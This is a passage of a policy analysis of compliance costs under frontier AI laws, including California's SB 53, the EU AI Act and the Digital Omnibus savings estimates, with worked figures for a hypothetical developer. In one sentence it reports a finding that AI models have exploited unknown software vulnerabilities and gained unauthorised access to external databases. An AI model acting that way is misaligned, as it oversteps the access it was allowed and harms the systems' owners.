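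Anthropic's published proposal of June 2026 has a financial test as well as a computing-power test. Sacks would have a point if computing power were the only test, because a model of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million to train at the rate implied by GPT-4's training cost, and many start-ups could afford that. Digital Applied (2026) describes the financial test as at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though the magazine thought a handful of well-funded ones might.

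If the October draft kept the second test, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. The few start-ups it covered could also afford the paperwork. Larkspur's highest estimate, $2.62 million, would be about 0.5% of $500 million in revenue, or 0.3% of $1 billion in research spending. A delayed release would be a greater danger to these companies than the cost of the paperwork.

The proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also closer to the frontier than Sacks's comparison with the leading models suggests, at least for one leading developer, Anthropic. EconoTimes puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold, but most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than ten times the threshold.

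Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Gizmodo reports that Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks co-founded, invested in an AI start-up while he was advising the White House, although he and the firm say they have sold much of their AI holdings. Anthropic would have to comply with its own bill, but it would also help decide what the bill contains. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes the opposite criticism to Sacks. He argues that the draft serves the company's business interests because it would let auditors certify themselves and make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft. Easy audits would be a strange choice if Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals, because rivals could buy them cheaply too.

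Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that regulation can slow development. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that the company's proposals would slow frontier developers and exempt smaller ones. Even if lawmakers want slower releases so that developers can test more, the lost profit is an indirect cost. An estimator should include it and list any reduction in risk separately, as a benefit.

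### What would show that companies left or held back

A relocation claim needs evidence that a company moved jobs or research that it would otherwise have kept in the state. Registering the company elsewhere is not enough, since the staff can stay. The timing of the move should fit the timing of the law, the move should free the company from some duty under the law, and documents from the time should name the law as a reason.

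Comparing covered developers with exempt AI companies in the same state would help separate the law's effect from other causes, such as taxes and rents. Suppose the two groups had been growing at the same pace before the law took effect, and that afterwards exempt companies increased their Californian staff by 25% and covered companies by 20%. If covered companies started with 15,000 jobs there, the gap would be 750 jobs. But with only about six covered developers, one company's new office in Texas could produce the whole gap, so the numbers would need support from that company's own records.

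The best evidence about a claimed delay is a release calendar that shows which step held up the launch. If Larkspur's model was ready on 1 March and lawyers then spent three weeks checking its transparency report, the law caused the delay, unless the company was also waiting for chips during those weeks. A rise in total investment doesn't rule out a loss, because investment might have risen faster without the law.

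SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test Encina's prediction directly. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and most of the evidence so far concerns companies that find the law tolerable. Anthropic published a compliance framework and praised the law's flexibility. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026, which makes a collapse in investment seem unlikely. But that figure doesn't show how much Anthropic spent in California, and a company that supported the law was unlikely to leave because of it.

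OpenAI is a more informative case, because in 2024 it predicted that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. By 2026 it supported yearly audits in Illinois and third-party reviews in a federal bill. It may have changed its mind about the costs, or it may prefer these measures to SB 1047's liability rules. No frontier developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for a move out of California.

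Nobody seems to have published a list, with documented reasons, of the models that developers have withheld or delayed in Europe since the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Without one, an estimator can still state how large an indirect cost would have to be to change the result. For Larkspur, the threshold is a delay of two to nine days a year.

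## Checking estimates against what happened

Direct compliance costs are easier to check than indirect ones, and researchers could compare an estimate with actual spending once a law has been in force for a year or two. Nobody appears to have done this for a frontier AI law. The European Commission published new figures on the AI Act in November 2025, but it based many of them on its 2021 assessment. The best evidence on how far compliance cost estimates differ from actual costs comes from American environmental and workplace safety rules.

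### How to compare a forecast with an outcome

A researcher first adjusts the forecast for changes to the law. For example, an estimate for an early draft of SB 53 might correctly include an auditor's fee, because legislators had not yet removed the audit. The researcher then finds out what companies spent, subtracts what they would have spent without the law, and puts the result and the forecast in the same year's prices.

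If the actual total differs from the forecast, the estimator may have misjudged the amount of work, the cost of each piece of work, or both. In the high estimate for Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, staff write three transparency reports a year at 200 hours each, which costs $120,000. If Larkspur releases only one model that needs a report, and that report takes 300 hours, it spends $60,000. That is half the forecast, although the report costs 50% more than expected. An estimator who looked only at the totals might halve the next forecast to $60,000, but a developer with three releases would spend $180,000.

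Compliance cost estimates are rarely checked against what happened, mostly because nobody has to do it. The committee staff who estimate a bill's cost move on to the next year's bills. Companies have little reason to track the hours they spend on each law, and few record what they were doing before a law passed. Harrington and Morgenstern (2004) also note in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* that the criteria for a successful estimate are not well established. A reviewer can judge an analysis by its scholarship or by whether its predictions came true. The CEPS study of the AI Act does fairly well as scholarship, since anyone can recalculate its €29,277 figure, but nobody has yet checked its predictions against actual costs.

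### US environmental and safety rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared official forecasts with later assessments of the same regulations. They looked only at direct costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 of the 25 environmental and occupational safety rules in their data and too low for six.

Many of the cost forecasts were too high because the rules achieved less than expected. If factories cut emissions by half as much as an agency predicted, they spend less, but the air also improves less. Harrington and colleagues attribute the errors in the predicted reductions to agencies' difficulty determining the baseline and to incomplete compliance by some companies, which can make a law cost less than forecast.

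Where agencies overestimated the cost per unit, unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason, especially for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let companies look for the cheapest way to cut emissions. Agencies also sometimes change a rule after estimating its cost, and several environmental laws encourage them to estimate the maximum cost instead of the most likely one. Companies have more reason to complain about a forecast that is too low than about one that is too high, so agencies hear more about underestimates.

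Later research supports the general pattern. Ten surveys of such comparisons each found that forecasts exceeded outcomes in most cases, but that does not prove that agencies are biased. Suppose an agency forecasts $100 million for each of three rules, and they cost $80 million, $80 million and $140 million. It overestimated two of the three, yet its total of $300 million was exactly right. Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome can mislead in the same way. If two rules with forecasts of $100 million each cost $50 million and $150 million, the ratios are 2 and 0.67. They average 1.33, which implies that the agency overestimated by a third, even though its total was again right.

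The evidence on individual rules is also incomplete. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviews peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most examined how companies complied, and some covered parts of the cost per unit. Such a study can show that factories chose a cheaper technology than the agency expected without showing what the whole rule cost.

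### How far this carries over to AI developers

These findings don't justify cutting every estimate for a frontier AI law by a fixed percentage. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out across 25 rules, but not when a reader has to judge a single estimate for SB 53.

Innovation could make AI laws cheaper to obey too. California State Assembly staff say SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers can therefore look for cheaper methods, though the time managers spend judging risks may not fall as quickly as the price of pollution equipment.

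The US rules often cut less pollution than expected, which lowered their total cost. Frontier AI laws could instead cost more in total than expected, because their computing thresholds are fixed and more companies may cross them as computing gets cheaper. If the EU's strictest model duties apply to only 5 to 15 providers, one more would raise the industry's total cost by roughly 7% to 20%. The number of transparency reports is also hard for outsiders to predict, because it depends on how often developers release models.

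Incomplete compliance makes it hard to compare estimated costs with actual spending. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but not whether its staff ran all the tests the developer committed to in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, low spending in the first year could mean that the law was cheap to comply with, that developers already did the required work, or that they left some of it undone.

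EU cybersecurity law shows how large this effect can be. The European Commission estimated what companies would save by reporting each incident once instead of to several authorities. At the current 1,340 reports a year, the saving would be about €295,000. If companies reported all of an estimated 188,800 incidents, it would be €41.5 million. Both calculations use the same cost of €440 per report, so the difference comes entirely from the number of reports. The estimate of 188,800 incidents relies on a survey by Cloudflare, which sells security services, and some of those incidents may have been too minor to report.

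The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers few cost forecasts to test, though it might seem a closer comparison than pollution rules because it also requires companies to document risks and report incidents. Voss (2022), a critic of the AI Act's impact assessment, complained that the Commission had not exactly quantified what the GDPR would cost businesses. In November 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the Commission still put the cost of reporting a data breach at €100 to €500, based on a 2012 consultation of small companies. Researchers can measure what companies did after 2018, for instance by comparing firms in Europe with similar ones elsewhere, but they have no forecast to check the results against. That method also needs thousands of firms on each side. The Commission estimates that the GDPR applies to about 11 million companies, but a frontier AI law covers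 only a handful, so the same method won't work for it.

### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws, gave the European Commission a chance to revisit its estimates for the AI Act. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission estimated that the whole package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. For the AI Act alone, the Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million a year.

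| Proposed change to the AI Act | How the Commission calculated the saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move supervision of some AI systems to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
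| Simplify documents for companies just above the small-business limit | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

At least half of the total comes from the training duty, known as AI literacy. Governments and members of parliament added it during the negotiations, so the 2021 assessment didn't cover it. Because the duty had applied since February 2025, companies could report what they had spent instead of guessing. The Commission surveyed signatories of its AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses.

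The published percentages are consistent with 36 answers to the question on literacy costs. Thirteen companies put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, six at €10,000 to €50,000, one at €50,000 to (apparently) €100,000, and three at more than €100,000. Using each range's midpoint, and €100,000 for the highest, gives an average of about €27,000 for those 23 companies. The Commission instead assumed "up to EUR 1 000 per company", reasoning that large companies were overrepresented in the survey and that many would train their staff anyway. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the figure should be €1,000 rather than €500 or €5,000. At €5,000, the saving would be €1.1 billion a year.

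(The saving of "at least €225 million" that the news site Eunews attributed to simpler technical documentation is probably the sum of the literacy and documentation rows. If so, documentation accounts for only about 1% of it.)

The second-largest saving depends on answers from even fewer companies. The Commission asked companies how much more the high-risk rules would cost them if there were no technical standards to follow. A fifth expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission's average of 34% appears to treat those companies as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 companies responding, so as few as nine may have supplied figures.

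Calling this saving yearly is also misleading, because companies avoid the extra cost only until the standards are ready. But the Commission did not count the ordinary cost of complying with the high-risk rules, which companies can also put off during the delay.

The smaller rows contain a mistake and a questionable choice. To count the companies that would benefit from simpler documents, the Commission started with 38,000 firms. It assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it and that 10% of the developers fall under the high-risk rules. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission used 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41%. For the cost of the documents, it used about €8,000, the sum of two amounts in the CEPS study. In 2021 it had reduced its cost estimate by about a third because companies already did some of the work. It made no such reduction when it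 estimated savings, which makes the law look cheaper to introduce than the savings estimate implies.

### Did the Commission revise its 2021 figures?

The Commission did not replace its 2021 estimates. It wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of companies' costs because most of the Act did not yet apply. It repeated that compliance would cost a company with standard business procedures around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The €10,000 is close to the €10,780 left in the 2021 calculation before the deduction for existing practice, and is not a new measurement.

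One input, the hourly wage, did change. The Commission used €40 for the registration duty, compared with the €32 that critics of the CEPS study had considered too low. Applying €40 to all the hours and staff posts in that study, which the Commission did not do, would raise its total from €29,277 to about €35,200.

It also did not fill the largest gap in the 2021 assessment. The proposal would let about 7,000 more companies use a simplified quality management system, but the Commission did not estimate the savings. If simplification saved a quarter of €80,100, the lowest set-up cost in the CEPS study for a company with 100 employees, those companies would make a one-time saving of about €140 million in total. This is a rough guess, since many of them would be smaller or already have a system, but it is far more than the €2.5 million for documents.

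The Council of the EU was more direct, describing the burden in its text of the amendment as "heavier than expected" because the standards and the national authorities were late. This is a revised view of the AI Act's cost, but it doesn't include a number. The savings estimates are for the Commission's proposal, not the negotiated amendment that came into force in July 2026, so an estimator should compare each measure with the final text before using its saving.

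None of the savings for businesses relate to the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The closest item is the €3.7 million for public authorities. The AI Office would take over supervision of at least 230 AI systems built on these models, plus up to 100 that are part of large online platforms. The Commission compared the 55 officials it would need with at least 117 in the member states. It expected companies to benefit from dealing with a single regulator, but did not estimate how much.

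### What the first year has shown

California designed SB 53 to produce evidence about AI risks, not compliance costs. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law as a way to learn more before making further policy. They point out that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent. If that happens, incident reporting will cost developers more than it did in the first year.

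The report treats some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a frontier AI framework should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The work SB 53 requires could therefore change a good deal without an amendment. A developer that wrote a short framework in 2026 may have to write a longer one later, and its first-year hours would then be a poor forecast of the hours it needs in later years.

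There seems to be no public count of the incident reports California has received. SB 53 exempts individual reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary without company names. These summaries will help check estimates of how much work there is, but not of what each report costs. There is also little evidence of how many people the state has working on the law, though the Office had asked for two posts to run it and one of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the Office.

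The nearest official estimate of how long an incident report takes is in the cybersecurity part of the Digital Omnibus analysis. The Commission assumed 12 hours to decide whether an incident is reportable, collect the data and submit the report, which would cost $2,400 at Larkspur's wage of $200 an hour. The high estimate for SB 53 assumed 100 hours, or $20,000. Both assumptions are plausible, because small and medium-sized companies told the Commission that a report could cost them from €500 to €35,000. When the Commission asked another group of companies at a meeting in October 2025, they could describe the expenses but not quantify them.

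There is even less evidence on the EU's duties for general-purpose models. They began in August 2025, a month before the AI Pact survey, but the costs the Commission reported from the survey are for AI literacy and the high-risk rules. The Commission has also been able to enforce the general-purpose duties only since August 2026.

No frontier developer appears to have disclosed how much it spends on complying with these laws. Company accounts are unlikely to show it, because US securities rules require listed companies to describe the effects of government regulation only where these are material, meaning that they matter to investors. Larkspur's highest estimate for three states, $2.62 million, is less than 0.1% of its revenue. A company could omit such an amount from its filings without hiding anything investors need to know. Filings are more likely to reveal a large fine or a blocked release,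 which would be material, than the cost of routine compliance.

### What a sound study would need

The most useful data would be the hours worked on each duty before and after the law took effect. Invoices for auditors and lawyers are easier to collect, but they leave out work by the developer's own staff. A researcher would also need the number of models, reports and incidents to separate the amount of work from its price.

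| Data | Who has it | How a government could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours for each duty, before and after the law | Developers | A new reporting duty, or a voluntary survey |
| Auditor's fee and what the audit covered | Developers and auditors | Illinois could require the fee in the published audit summary |
| Number of reports and incidents | State agencies and the AI Office | Agencies could publish totals |
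| Regulator's budget and fees | Agencies in New York and Illinois | State budget documents |
| Release dates and the reasons for any delay | Developers | A voluntary agreement, or a legislative subpoena |

The EU's AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply. That power probably doesn't cover payroll records for a study of costs, so the Commission would have to rely on surveys or ask for a new power. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a "fitness check" will examine the cumulative impact of the EU's digital laws, and a consultation on it closed in March 2026.

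Studying the cumulative cost of these laws may also be more realistic than studying the cost of a single one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If Larkspur writes one framework that satisfies California, New York, Illinois and the EU, its records will show the cost of that framework but not each government's share. Splitting the cost equally would be arbitrary. It would be more useful to report the cost of the common work once and list only the extra hours for each jurisdiction.

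As with claims about relocation, statistics alone can't show much because there are too few large developers. A company's own records could show, for example, whether it set up a new testing team because of the law or because of a new model. Developers would want confidentiality, since a security budget or a list of delayed releases would be useful to rivals. An agency could keep the records private and publish only cost ranges, though even these can reveal a lot when only six companies supply the data.

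Illinois offers the best opportunity so far to check estimates against actual hours, because New York dropped its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York did so after heavy industry influence. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so developers that began recording their hours in January 2027 would have a full year of figures from before audits are required. For the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors, that year will include voluntary audits, so a study would have to record what those audits cover.
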